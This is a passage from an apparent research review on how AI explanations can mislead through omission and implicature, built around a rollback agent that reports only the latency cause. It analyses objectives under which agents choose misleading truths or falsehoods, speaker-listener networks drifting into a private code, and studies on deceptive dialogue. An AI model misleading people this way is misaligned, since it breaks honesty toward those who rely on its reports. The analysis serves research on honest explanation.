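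A truth score alone would not help the engineer either, because it applies only to literal content. "I rolled back because the latency test failed" gets the full score, however misleading it is. *Optimal Assertions, and what they Implicate* (Benz and van Rooij) gives a stricter rule, under which the speaker chooses the most useful of the *true* utterances. This rules out useful falsehoods but still allows true statements that suggest false ones.

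### The release example under each objective

Suppose the engineer can fix the latency problem alone or check both latency and security. Fixing latency alone is worth 1 if latency was the only cause. If security was also a cause, it is worth −4, because the next release will still have the security problem. Checking both takes longer and is worth 0.5 in either case.

Both causes are in fact real, and the agent reports only "latency". As before, an engineer who expects an informative speaker with α = 1 becomes 80% sure that latency was the only cause. The expected value of fixing latency alone is:

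0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0

Checking both is worth 0.5, so the engineer checks both, and would do the same after the full report, "latency and security". The two reports have the same decision value, so if the longer one carries any penalty, the agent will choose the shorter one.

The other objectives favour the full report. The log probability of the truth is log 0.2, or about −1.6, after the short report and log 1 = 0 after the full one. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring report therefore gives the full one if its extra penalty is below about 1.6. A 10% cap on the belief that latency was the only cause rules out the short report regardless of the penalty.

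| Objective | "Latency" | "Latency and security", before cost | When the agent gives the full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the truth | −1.6 | 0 | If its extra cost is below about 1.6 |
| Decision value | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never, if it costs anything extra |
| False-belief cap of 10% | Forbidden: 80% belief in a falsehood | Allowed: 0% belief in it | Always |

The costs in the first two rows are in different units, so a cost of 1 means different things for the two objectives. The calculation also assumes that the engineer does not expect the agent to save words. If the engineer knew the cost of the full report, its absence would be less informative, and the limit of 1.6 would fall to about 1.3.

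The decision-value result holds only if the engineer stays cautious. They switch to fixing only latency once they are more than 90% sure it was the only cause. A quiet security dashboard could make them that sure, if a quiet dashboard is more than 2.25 times as likely without a security problem as with one. At α = 4, the short report alone makes the engineer 95% sure, so they fix only latency and lose 4 instead of gaining 0.5. The full report is then worth up to 4.5 in extra cost.

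An engineer who sometimes makes poor choices also needs the full report. With β = 1, the engineer fixes latency alone 38% of the time after the short report, but 1% after the full one. The full report is then worth about 1.65 more.

Making the mistake less serious can make the omission more harmful. If fixing latency alone had a payoff of -1 instead of -4 when both causes were real, its expected value after the short report would be 0.6. The engineer would choose it over checking both and lose 1, so the full report would be worth 1.5 more than the short one. With the larger penalty, the engineer is cautious and checks both, so the false belief does not affect decision value. This is a serious weakness in an objective meant to prevent misleading explanations, because a listener who is cautious in one decision may still be harmed by the false belief in another.

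The example also shows what can happen when reports need not be true. Suppose latency was the only cause, and the agent plans for a literal listener who always takes the action that looks best. After the true report "latency", this listener thinks it equally likely that latency was the only cause and that latency and security were both causes, and checks both. After the false report "security", the listener also checks both. Each report earns 0.5, so an agent maximising decision value has no reason to choose the true one.

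### Whose idea of usefulness?

An omission can be harmless if it does not affect the listener's decision. Benz and van Rooij describe a tourist in Amsterdam who asks where she can buy Italian wine. Both the central station and the Bijenkorf, a department store, sell it, but she needs only one place. "At the central station" is as useful to her as the full list. It does not suggest that the Bijenkorf has none, because she knows that the speaker is trying to help her buy a bottle and does not expect him to name every shop.

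The engineer is misled because they expect a complete list of causes, but an agent that maximises decision value gives only what affects the next action. Telling the engineer that the agent names only one cause would reduce the problem without removing it, because the engineer would still think a single cause twice as likely as two.

Decision value also has to reflect what will actually happen, not what the listener expects. Benz and van Rooij first measure an answer's value by how well the listener *expects* to do after hearing it. At α = 4, an engineer who hears "latency" expects to earn 0.74 by fixing latency alone, compared with 0.5 after the full report. An agent that maximised this expectation would choose the short report because it makes the engineer overconfident. Benz and van Rooij then argue that the speaker's own assessment of the listener's action should count. Harding and colleagues'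 formula also uses the true world.

As with Cawsey's GIBBER, a speaker who wants to mislead could use the same predictions. An agent that wanted to hide the security problem could choose "latency" because it makes the false belief 80% likely, so honesty has to come from the speaker's objective. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) studies speakers who want to persuade and how listeners should allow for a hidden agenda.

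### What a false-belief cap requires

A false-belief cap removes some utterances before the agent compares the rest. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) uses a similar rule in an RSA model of Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying something like "It is raining, but I don't believe it is." Such a sentence can be true, but people do not normally assert it. The speaker in the model chooses the most informative utterance that a norm permits. A false-belief cap would work the same way, but which utterances it permits would depend on what the listener is likely to conclude.

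The nearest existing measure is belief misalignment, from Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues' *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025). It measures how far a listener's beliefs are from the truth after a conversation. In one of their scenarios, a language model tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and another model estimates what the buyer believes about each of the house's features. Belief misalignment matched human judgements of deception more closely than any other measure they tested. Training a model to reduce it cut deceptive behaviour by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models.

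Belief misalignment covers all the listed facts together, so accurate beliefs about some could hide a serious error about another. A cap prevents this by applying to each named falsehood separately. But someone has to name the falsehoods, and several small errors can add up. If the listener gives each of nine competing falsehoods a probability of 10%, none exceeds the cap, but the truth also gets only 10%.

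The cap must also specify whether it applies to silence. Before any report, the engineer gives each of the three possible worlds a probability of one-third, which already exceeds a 10% cap. If the cap applies to silence, the agent must correct beliefs it did not cause. A weaker rule would forbid only reports that raise the engineer's probability for a falsehood. This rule would let the agent say nothing, but would still forbid the report "latency", which raises the engineer's belief that latency was the only cause from 33% to 80%.

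The rule also does not specify what the agent should communicate. With a limit of 40%, it would permit the agent to report just that "something went wrong", which leaves the probabilities unchanged. To be useful, the agent still has to choose the most informative or most helpful of the permitted reports.

Sometimes no report satisfies the cap. If an alert has room for only one cause, but latency and security are both real causes, naming either one exceeds the cap. The designer then needs a fallback, such as "several causes, see the full report". This gives less information about latency but does not suggest that it was the only cause.

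### Who decides which false conclusions matter?

If the speaker optimises decision value, whoever sets the rewards decides which errors count. In the release example, the designer chose the −4 and assumed that the reader was the engineer. Suppose a security analyst also reads the report and opens an investigation if there is at least a 50% chance that security played a part. The analyst puts that chance at 67% before reading the report and at 20% after reading "latency", and so does not investigate. The omission does not change the engineer's decision, but it stops an investigation that should have happened.

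Harding and colleagues discuss a similar problem using the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson's example of a fatal road accident. A doctor might blame multiple haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake and a city planner tall shrubs at the turning. Harding and colleagues think all four describe parts of the same causal story, and that the best part to mention depends on the audience's decision. This approach works well for one audience, but a rollback report may have several, and a sentence that is complete enough for one can mislead another.

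Weighting the possible decisions helps only if the designer has thought of them. If one reader in ten is a security analyst, and a missed investigation carries a penalty of 5, the full report raises the average score by 0.5. A designer who leaves out analysts will not count this benefit. A cap has the same weakness if nobody lists "security was not a cause" as a falsehood to check. The company that supplies the agent may also have a reason to omit falsehoods that make its product look good, so the people who rely on the reports should help write the list of falsehoods.

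They can also help decide how strict the limits should be. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) proposes adding a maxim to Grice's that requires speakers to consider what is at stake for the listener. In its example, Norma forms her beliefs carefully but is sometimes wrong. She believes it will not rain, and Bob is about to rely on this in a high-stakes decision. Before telling him, Norma should ask herself whether she would rely on her belief in his position. She would not, and she should take that into account.

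The designer can also use the stakes to choose a cap. The engineer makes the wrong choice only when more than 90% sure that latency was the only cause, so a 90% cap would be enough to protect that decision. The analyst's decision needs a 50% cap. A 10% cap is stricter than either needs, but it gives some protection to readers whose decisions the designer has not foreseen.

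## How does a speaker decide what can safely be left out?

People draw conclusions from needless details as well as from missing ones, so a speaker can mislead them by saying too much or too little. A complete report also takes up the listener's attention. The speaker therefore needs some way to tell which facts the listener can do without.

### Why listing everything is no cure

People have limited attention, so a long message leaves less time for others. Das, Duff and colleagues (2025), in *Planning Ahead with RSA*, built this constraint into a simulated system that warns people about problems with drones. "Drone 4 battery level is low" takes three time steps to say, and a beep takes one. While the longer message plays, the system cannot give any other warning. A written report doesn't block other messages, but an engineer who has to read through twenty passed checks may skim past the one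 that failed.

Needless details can also change what people believe, as Reiter suspected in the case of the brown wooden table. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, measured this with short stories about everyday activities. In one story, John comes home from the grocery store and his roommate remarks, "He paid the cashier!" Participants then rated how often John usually pays, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Other participants gave ratings without seeing the remark. Each version of the experiment had 700 participants, and the table gives averages across 24 stories:

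| Form of the remark | Rating without the remark | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 |

Readers apparently reasoned that nobody would mention the payment unless it was unusual for John. Two comparisons support this explanation. Remarks about less predictable events, such as "He got some apples!", did not lower the ratings. The remark about paying also had little effect when the story had already said that John rarely pays. The inference was much weaker without the exclamation mark or "Oh yeah", so an agent that must include a routine fact should probably state it without emphasis.

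Unneeded reasons may raise suspicion too. In *The lady doth protest too much!*, Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues modelled a speaker who makes the effort to give reasons only when the listener might disagree. A listener who expects this, and hears several reasons for an apparently sensible action, can infer that there was something to object to. Their experiment confirmed that people draw this inference, but gave only tentative evidence that it makes the argument less convincing. If an agent gave five reasons for a routine rollback, the engineer might wonder whether the rollback was the right decision.

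Explaining something basic can also imply that the listener is ignorant. In a small study in *Tell Me Something I Do Not Know* (Zong, 2024), 30 people read conversations in which a speaker explained a topic from scratch to one friend but not to another. They rated the friend who got the basic explanation as knowing less. A pilot with 100 people had found no effect, which Zong attributes to confusing questions. The participants were onlookers, so the study doesn't show how the friend would have felt.

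### Working out what the listener has wrong

*Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for choosing what to include. It treats a "why" question as a sign that the asker is mistaken about the world. The explainer works out what the asker probably has wrong, then chooses the statements that best correct it.

Alice assumes that Bob usually asks "why?" when something surprises him, and very rarely otherwise. His earlier silence is therefore informative as well. If he watched something happen and asked nothing, he was probably expecting it. For each picture m that Bob might have, Alice calculates:

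P(m | Bob's behaviour) ∝ P(m) · P(asks now | m) · Π P(stayed silent at step i | m), multiplied over all earlier steps i

Next, she values each possible explanation u by how well Bob would predict events after hearing it:

V(u) = E[Σ γᵏ · p(event k steps from now | Bob's corrected picture)], summed from k = 0

E is the average over the pictures Bob might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much Alice cares about sparing Bob confusion later. If γ is 0, she cares only about the question he has just asked.

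Alice subtracts two costs from this value. The transmission cost rises with the number of statements. The social cost rises with the number of statements that Bob probably knows already, because telling people what they know can embarrass them or make them doubt that the speaker understood their question. Like an RSA speaker, Alice then favours explanations with higher scores.

### The town map

Chandra and colleagues tested the method on a map of a small town with a bank, a cash machine and two convenience stores, East-Mart and West-Mart. Alice is taking Bob to buy a snack and normally walks to the nearest store. Four things might change her route: Main Street may be closed for a parade, she may need cash, West-Mart may be closed, and the bank workers may be on strike. At some point Bob asks, "Wait, why are we going this way?"

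For each of the four conditions, Alice can say that it holds, say that it doesn't, or leave it out, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible explanations. In the model, she can say only true things, so 16 of these are available in any one scenario.

In one scenario, Alice and Bob walk east and Bob says nothing. When they turn south, he asks why. West-Mart is closed and Alice doesn't need cash, but she doesn't know which of these facts Bob is missing. If he had thought West-Mart was open, the walk east should have surprised him. His silence therefore suggests he knows it is closed and wrongly thinks she needs cash.

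As an example with invented numbers, suppose Bob has exactly one of these two facts wrong, both mistakes are equally likely beforehand, and either would make the turn south surprising. He asks a question 80% of the time when something surprises him and 1% of the time when it doesn't. The probability that he would stay silent and then ask is 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 if he is wrong about the cash, and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if he is wrong about West-Mart. Alice can therefore be 0.792 / (0.792 + 0.16), or about 83%, sure that his mistake is about the cash.

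Now suppose that clearing up Bob's confusion is worth 1, each statement costs 0.1 to say, and each statement he already knows has a social cost of 0.5. Ignoring later confusion, the scores are:

| What Alice says | Chance that it clears up the confusion | Score without social cost | Score with social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't need cash" | 83% | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| "West-Mart is closed" | 17% | 0.07 | −0.35 |
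| Both | 100% | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Alice does best to say both things if there is no social penalty, because a second statement guards against a wrong guess. With the penalty, she should mention only the cash. Participants in the experiment had no clear favourite in this scenario, but they preferred the statement about cash to the one about West-Mart.

### What people chose to say

Chandra and colleagues recruited 100 people and excluded five who failed most of the comprehension checks. Each person completed nine rounds, and there were 15 scenarios in all. In each round they saw the route and Bob's question, then ticked any of four true statements for Alice to say, or none. The researchers fitted the full model and four variants to these choices. In the table, r² is the share of the variation in people's choices that each model accounts for:

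| Model | r² |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.88 |
| Alice doesn't infer Bob's beliefs, and assumes he expects nothing unusual | 0.86 |
| Alice ignores Bob's future confusion | 0.81 |
| No social cost, but Alice plans for a listener who reasons about her choice of words | 0.73 |
| No social cost | 0.51 |

The social cost made the largest difference. In a scenario where Alice turns east because she needs cash, most people had her give only that reason. Without a social cost, the model also gave some probability to her adding that Main Street was open, which people almost never chose. A deeper speaker, similar to the anticipating speaker, reduced this problem but did not remove it.

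It is less clear that the penalty for redundancy is social. Participants ticked boxes for an imaginary Bob, and no one asked them whether a redundant statement would offend him. They may have left out that a street was open because they thought it was irrelevant to his question. Either reason would lead to the same omission, so the experiment supports a penalty for redundancy but doesn't show its source.

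Speakers' concern about later confusion explains why people sometimes told Bob more than he had asked. In another scenario, Alice is walking to the cash machine because she needs cash and the bank is closed. Those two facts answer Bob's question, but people also had her say that Main Street was closed. Otherwise Bob would be puzzled again on the way back, when she didn't take Main Street to East-Mart. The rollback agent could also check whether leaving something out would cause confusion later. If the engineer fixes the latency problem and the agent then blocks the release again because of the security alert, the engineer will be surprised, so the agent should mention the alert now.

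Inferring Bob's beliefs from his behaviour added very little, raising r² from 0.86 to 0.88. This result doesn't show that speakers can do without a listener model, because the variant without inference still included a Bob who expected nothing unusual. The full model also gave this Bob by far the highest prior probability. In this town, a sensible default listener was nearly enough, but it may not be where people's knowledge differs more.

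It is also risky to assume that a listener who asks nothing already understands. In the model, Alice knows that Bob saw every step of the walk, but an engineer who asked nothing about a security alert may have understood it or may never have seen it. If the engineer never saw it, an agent that assumed otherwise would leave out what the engineer needed. The model also does not predict implicatures. Bob updates his picture only on what Alice says and concludes nothing from what she omits, so the model could not predict that "latency" suggests "only latency".

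Chandra and colleagues have also used the method in a tool that explains surprising behaviour in the programming language JavaScript. For example, adding two empty lists gives an empty piece of text, where most programmers would expect an error. The tool represents a user's misconceptions as bugs in a JavaScript interpreter, the program that runs the code. It searches for a buggy interpreter that would have produced a different result, then explains only the rules that interpreter gets wrong.

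### Simulating what the listener will do

When an explanation is a set of instructions, a speaker can check a draft by simulating someone who follows it. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, did this with directions to hidden treasure in small grid mazes. The writer of the directions could see the whole map, but the person following them saw only the area around their current position. The simulation works as follows:

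1. A language model translates the directions into a rough plan. The plan lists likely moves and marks which parts of the maze look promising.
2. A simulated walker follows the plan, seeing only what is nearby.
3. If the plan is unusable or keeps leading to dead ends, the walker requests a new translation.
4. After several attempts, the program scores the directions.

The score is:

U = −α · (average number of translations requested) − β · (length of the shortest successful path) + γ · (share of attempts that reached the treasure)

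Here α, β and γ are weights, unrelated to the earlier uses of those letters. Like decision value, the score depends on how well the listener does, and not on how much the directions say. Zhou and colleagues used it to pick a good, a medium and a bad set of directions for each map, then tested the ranking on people:

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Write directions for each of 24 maps | 1,200 sets of directions, averaging 21 words |
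| 2 | 50 | Rate how helpful the selected directions are | Ratings rose by about 18 points with each step from bad to medium to good |
| 3 | 50 | Find the treasure without directions | Provided a baseline |
| 4 | 150 | Find the treasure with one set of directions per map | Paths were about 7.7 steps shorter than without directions, and each step up in quality shortened them by about 3.7 |

The number of words in the directions did not reliably predict how helpful people found them once the model's score was taken into account. The simulated walker had trouble with both very long and very short directions. Zhou and colleagues classed 151 sets of directions as overcomplicated, with an average of 38 words, and 61 as too compressed, with an average of 6. In a long list of turns, one wrong step threw off all the rest.

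The writers wrote more for mazes with many corridors and dead ends (a correlation of 0.73) and less for those with many open junctions. They did not write more when the treasure was further away. Zhou and colleagues suggest that writers spell out the route when a wrong turn would be hard to recover from, and only point towards the goal when recovery would be easy. By that rule, the agent should mention the security alert, because the engineer might discover the mistake only after releasing the faulty version again.

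Which directions help also depends on how hard the task is. Directions that named specific moves led to paths of about 25 steps, compared with 34 for those that didn't. On difficult maps, though, people rated moves alone as less helpful than moves combined with a landmark or a description of where the treasure was. A landmark repeats some of what the moves already imply, but it helps a lost walker get back on track, so a rule that removed every redundant word would remove that help.

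The simulated walker's performance did not always reflect what people wanted. Fifteen sets of directions scored highly with human raters but poorly in the simulation. They averaged 35 words and often included exact step counts, which the simulated walker had trouble following. A system that relied on this simulation would cut details that people valued.

### Letting the listener fill the gaps

The alert system designed by Das, Duff and colleagues leaves out information on purpose. It estimates what the user already knows, compares every possible sequence of alerts over seven time steps, and picks the one that should give the user the most accurate beliefs about urgent problems. If the user already expects drone 3's battery to fail, "battery low" may be enough, and the system can use the time saved to describe a problem they don't expect. This planner beat simpler versions in 800 trials, but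 both the trials and the users were simulated.

In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested the planner on 114 people. Participants watched 24 changing numbers, six for each of four drones, and clicked any that reached a dangerous level. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. A briefing told participants in advance about 26 of the 35 problems in half of the scenes and 10 of the 35 in the other half. The planner chose the spoken alerts for 58 participants. The other 56 heard a standard system that announced each problem in full, in the order the problems arose, until it ran out of time.

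In one scene, the briefing had covered all three problems: drone 1's altitude, drone 2's battery and drone 2's entry into a no-fly zone. The planner said only "battery", "altitude" and "no-fly zone", while the standard system had time for just two full alerts. In another scene, the briefing had covered only the first of three problems. The planner skipped that one and announced the other two in full. The standard system announced the known problem and the second one, but never reached the third.

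| Problems caught | Planner | Standard system |
|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Scenes with a thorough briefing | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Scenes with a sparse briefing | 86.0% | 74.5% |

The difference after a thorough briefing was not statistically significant, so the planner helped mainly when people had been told little. Das and colleagues had predicted the reverse, since listeners who know more can fill in more. The planner gave 15 of its 21 shortened alerts in the thoroughly briefed scenes, where it helped least. In the other scenes, it gave mostly full alerts, but used them for problems the briefing had missed. Across all scenes, it announced 94% of the unbriefed problems, compared with 38% for the standard system. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from skipping what people already knew rather than from shortening alerts, which may be why the prediction failed.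 This remains uncertain because the planner changed the choice, timing and wording of alerts all at once.

### When people could fill in the rest

People coped well with most shortened alerts. Their first click afterwards was correct 92.7% of the time, whereas someone relying only on the words would have been right 29% of the time. By the end of the scene, they had found a problem that fitted the alert in 95.3% of cases, compared with 97.9% for full alerts. They also reached it about half a second sooner, measured from the start of the alert, because the shorter wording saved more time than they lost by thinking longer after it ended.

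The 29% figure makes the inference look more impressive than it was, because the screen supplied much of the missing information. Participants who heard "battery" could look at four battery readings and see which was low. Prior knowledge also played a part, since people were more likely to click first on a reading they had expected to become dangerous, even after Das and colleagues controlled for the number displayed.

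People did worse when a shortened alert covered several problems. The 95.3% counts an alert as understood if the participant found any one of the problems it could refer to. For alerts that covered two problems, they found both only 70% of the time. The chance of catching any particular problem fell as the alerts became broader:

| Alert | Chance of catching each problem it covered |
|---|---|
| Full | 97.3% |
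| Shortened, covering one problem | 88.8% |
| Shortened, covering two | 82.4% |
| Shortened, covering three | 72.7% |

People may have missed some of the second problems because they read "battery" exhaustively, finding one low battery and assuming the word meant only that one. They may also have run out of time.

The setting made it easier for people to fill gaps because they had been told that the assistant received the same briefing, so they had reason to think it knew what they knew. In an earlier experiment that Das and colleagues describe, people read less into an ambiguous message when they believed it came from ChatGPT rather than an adult. The planner's estimate of what people knew was also accurate by design, because it was based on the briefing they had just read, whereas an agent in ordinary use would have to guess.

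### What can safely go unsaid

An omission did little harm in these studies when the listener already knew the missing fact or could check it before acting. The drone display made checking easy. The planner's own formula for a user's belief depends on this, where a is the attention that an alert draws to a reading:

new belief = a · (true value) + (1 − a) · (old belief)

In this model, more attention always moves the user's belief closer to the truth, because the user looks at the reading and sees the correct number. An alert can fail to help, but it can never create a false belief. By contrast, nothing in the report prompts the engineer who reads "latency" to open the security log, and the omission suggests that there is no need to.

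Of the three groups, only Das and colleagues measured listeners' beliefs about the facts. Participants marked each reading "yes", "maybe" or "no" before each scene for whether it would become dangerous, and afterwards for whether it had. The planner's users caught more problems, but their beliefs afterwards were no more accurate overall than the other group's. One of them wrote that they forgot each problem as the next came up. The score also covered only readings that had become dangerous, so it would miss someone who wrongly thought a healthy drone was failing. And it averaged problems the assistant had announced with those it had left out, so it cannot show whether people took silence to mean that all was well.

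The other two studies provide no such evidence. Chandra and colleagues asked people what Alice should say, but no real person in Bob's position heard it. Zhou and colleagues recorded ratings and routes, but a long route could result from either a false belief or too little information.

Kravtchenko and Demberg's design could fill this gap, although they used it to study needless remarks about fictional people. One group of engineers would read that the agent rolled back because the latency test failed, another would read the full report, and a third would read only that a rollback had happened. Each group would then estimate how likely it was that security played a part. If the first group's estimate was lower than the third's, the short explanation would have created a false belief, rather than just failing to correct one.

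## Do listener models improve explanations of machine-learning predictions?

Most tools that explain machine-learning predictions have no model of the reader. Feng and Tan (2022), in *Pragmatic AI Explanations*, illustrate this with LIME, which scores each word of a sentence or region of a picture by how much it influenced a prediction. Designers usually display the scores as colours, with blue for parts that supported the prediction, red for parts that counted against it and darker shades for stronger effects. They assume that readers can tell the colours apart, know which one means support and can judge the strength of an effect from its shade. A colour-blind reader, or one used to maps where red means "more", may draw a false conclusion from an accurate display.

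Feng and Tan compare such tools to RSA's informative speaker and argue that the tools should instead plan for a pragmatic listener, as the anticipating speaker does.

Systems that learn to explain from human examples have a related problem. In e-SNLI, a well-known dataset, people highlighted the words that mattered most for an answer and wrote explanations as they would for another person. Readers may interpret an explanation differently when they know it comes from a machine, so a system trained on these examples learns to produce explanations suited to the wrong listener. The ChatGPT experiment that Das and colleagues describe suggests that readers do interpret machine explanations differently.

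Feng and Tan propose two remedies but tested neither. A system could learn from readers' reactions, for example by showing half of its users one colour scheme and half another, and choosing whichever works best for each user. Alternatively, researchers could collect explanations written by people posing as an AI, for readers who believe they are dealing with one. Feng and Tan warn that a system can only approximate what its reader takes for granted, and that the error is hard to measure.

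### Training a speaker and a listener together

*Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that explains the predictions of an existing image classifier, such as one that names the species of bird in a photograph. The system uses two neural networks, a speaker and a listener. The speaker receives the classifier's internal representation of the image and produces a short list of claims, such as "yellow belly: yes" or "striped wing: no". The listener receives only these claims and guesses what the classifier predicted. The speaker learns which claims to make from the listener's guesses.

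A good explanation u of an image x should be true of the image and should lead the listener to the prediction ŷ:

score(u) = log P(u | x) + α · log P_L(ŷ | u)

The first term measures fidelity to the image. It rises with the share of claims that are true, although a true claim that the bird *lacks* a feature earns only 0.4 of a point, since such claims are easy to find. The second term measures utility, or how probable the listener thinks the classifier's actual prediction is. Here, α is the weight on utility, not the rationality parameter. Training alternates between the two networks:

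1. The speaker produces four explanations of each image.
2. The program ranks them by score, which gives six pairs of a better and a worse explanation.
3. The speaker learns to favour the better one in each pair.
4. The listener practises guessing predictions from new explanations by the updated speaker.
5. The cycle repeats.

Because the listener learns from the speaker's actual choices, it comes to resemble RSA's pragmatic listener, but through training instead of explicit calculation. The method needs only comparisons between explanations, so people could supply them. Teneggi and colleagues, however, used simulated listeners for training.

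They compared a pragmatic speaker trained with α = 0.2 to a literal speaker trained for fidelity alone (α = 0). Each speaker had its own listener. They also tested V-IP, an earlier method that repeatedly picks the most informative next claim.

| Images | Possible predictions | Claims per explanation | Literal | V-IP | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 6 | 13% | 26% | 53% |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 300 | 12 | 34% | 51% | 67% |
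| Chest X-rays | 2 | 4 | 85% | n/a | 99% |

The percentages measure how often the listener guessed the classifier's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. Pragmatic explanations did much better on all three sets of images, although V-IP overtook them with longer explanations.

The score can still favor a list that contains a false claim. Suppose the speaker can choose between six true claims that leave the listener 5% sure of the prediction and six claims, one of them false, that make the listener 95% sure. The first list scores 1 + 0.2 × log 0.05, or about 0.40. The second scores 5/6 + 0.2 × log 0.95, or about 0.82, so the speaker learns to choose it. In the chest X-ray experiment, the pragmatic speaker made more false claims than the literal one, but there was little difference for birds. As with the decision-value speakers studied by Sumers and colleagues, a designer who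 wants only true statements has to forbid false ones outright.

### Forty people and five birds

Teneggi and colleagues then tested the bird explanations on 40 people recruited online. Participants learned to recognise five species, labelled A to E so that the names gave no clues. They saw two photographs of each species, had to pass three quizzes and could consult a picture guide throughout. In each of 20 trials they read a list of claims and picked a species without seeing the bird. The lists came from a random speaker, the literal speaker, V-IP, the pragmatic speaker and a "topic" speaker. The topic speaker was a pragmatic speaker trained to favour claims about head, colour and pattern, which the researchers assumed people find easier to judge than bills, tails and shapes.

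The pragmatic explanations, especially the topic speaker's, improved people's overall accuracy, but the choice of species made this result more likely. Teneggi and colleagues chose five species by going down a list ranked by the average accuracy of the two pragmatic speakers' listener models, while also looking for a mix of shared and distinctive traits. The models' accuracy on these five ranged from 83% to 100%, compared with 53% for the pragmatic listener across all 200 species. The study therefore tested pragmatic explanations on species where they worked best, so it does not show how much they would help people with a typical bird.

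Even for these species, the listener models were a poor guide to which explanation people would understand better. Teneggi and colleagues discuss three species in detail:

| Species | Speaker | Listener model's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | Pragmatic | 100% | 52% |
| | Topic | 96% | 79% |
| Wilson's warbler | Pragmatic | 83% | 60% |
| | Topic | 96% | 36% |
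| Black-and-white warbler | Pragmatic | 100% | 71% |
| | Topic | 87% | 94% |

In all three cases, people had more trouble understanding the speaker whose listener model did better. These reversals may be partly due to chance, because the models' accuracies are close together and each human figure is based on about 32 answers. But a designer who used these models to choose between the two speakers would have chosen the wrong one every time. People also chose from only five species, while the models chose from 200.

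For the goldfinch, the problem was that the pragmatic speaker made three mentions of yellow, which also fits Wilson's warbler. The topic speaker added the black wings and black forehead that set the goldfinch apart. For Wilson's warbler, Teneggi and colleagues think people needed the details about its bill, which the topic speaker had learned to avoid.

The literal speaker's description of the goldfinch did even worse. It listed six true facts, including a cone-shaped bill and a solid-coloured belly, but did not mention that the bird is yellow. Only 6% of answers were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing. Participants may have ruled the goldfinch out because they assumed that anyone describing a bright yellow bird would mention its colour. They were not asked about their reasoning, but this result would be expected if people treat an omission as evidence.

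### True claims that were not the reasons

The speaker's claims describe the bird, but the classifier may not have relied on them, as Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge. Only the fidelity term limits which claims the speaker can choose, whereas many earlier methods try to find the concepts a classifier uses.

Suppose the classifier recognises a seabird mainly by the water behind it. The vocabulary for birds consists of 312 descriptions of their appearance, so no explanation could mention the water. The speaker might list a hooked bill and grey wings instead. Both descriptions are true, and the listener guesses the species, but the list carries a false implicature. Someone who reads it as an explanation will conclude that the classifier used the bill and wings, and will be surprised when the classifier fails on the same bird photographed over land.

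The rollback agent could do the same. It might say, "Response times were high and three customers had complained." That might be true and might let an engineer guess that the agent rolled the release back. But if the agent acted only on the security alert, neither fact was its reason.

Teneggi and colleagues offer some evidence that the explanations are connected to the classifier. The pragmatic listener did better on species the classifier recognised well, with a rank correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.25 for the literal listener. For everyday objects, the figures were 0.73 and 0.41. These correlations show that the explanations carry information about how well the classifier handles each class, but not whether they reflect why it made a particular prediction. The human study can't settle that question, because participants identified birds and were never asked what the classifier had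 relied on. As a more direct remedy, Teneggi and colleagues suggest that future work count a claim towards fidelity only if statistical tests show that it matters to the classifier.

### Could the speaker and listener invent a private code?

Two networks that train together may also settle on meanings that nobody else shares. Suppose the speaker mentions a black eye whenever, and only when, the classifier predicts a goldfinch, although many other birds have black eyes. The listener will soon learn that "black eye" means goldfinch. The speaker's claims will all be true and the listener will always guess correctly, but a person reading "black eye" will learn almost nothing.

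Teneggi and colleagues found that explanations for different photographs of the same bird species were more alike than the birds' actual features, and that claims about missing features barely changed from one photograph to the next. They suggest that the speaker may cooperate with the listener by finding a constant explanation for each label, which would identify the species but reveal little about the individual photograph.

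The human study rules out a completely private code. Participants had never practised with the speaker, yet in the three species above they were right between 36% and 94% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing, so the claims must have kept much of their ordinary meaning. But the gap between 100% for the listener model and 52% for people on the pragmatic goldfinch explanation may be partly due to conventions that only the network had learned. It may also reflect the fact that participants had seen just two photographs of each bird. A test on randomly chosen species, with a listener network that had never trained with the speaker, would help to separate these causes.

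### How to measure a false belief

A reader who can guess the prediction may still be wrong about the reasons for it, so researchers need other tests. Suppose the latency failure and the security alert would each have been enough to trigger the rollback, and an engineer has read only about latency:

| Test | Question | Answer from an engineer who thinks latency was the only cause |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the decision | Did the agent keep the release or roll it back? | "Rolled it back", which is correct |
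| Predict behaviour in a changed case | What would the agent have done if the latency test had passed? | "Kept it", which is wrong |
| State the conclusion | How likely is it that security played a part? | Far too low |

Asking listeners to guess the decision does not detect the false belief, but asking them about a changed case does, provided the researcher picks a case where the truth and the suspected false belief lead to different answers. Asking what the agent would do if latency got even worse would not have detected it, because both would have led to "roll it back".

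Asking the engineer directly gives the clearest evidence of what they believe, but it can also change what they believe. A question about security may make the engineer suspect for the first time that there was a security problem. A researcher can reduce this risk by first asking the engineer to list all the causes in their own words.

Asking people whether they *understand* is much less useful. Berman's doctoral thesis, *What do you base that conclusion on?* (2026), reviews two studies that show why. Chromik and colleagues found that people who saw charts of which features had influenced individual predictions overestimated how well they understood the system as a whole. Eiband and colleagues found that people felt they understood a system better after any explanation, even one that revealed nothing about how it worked.

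### Predicting a language model's next answer

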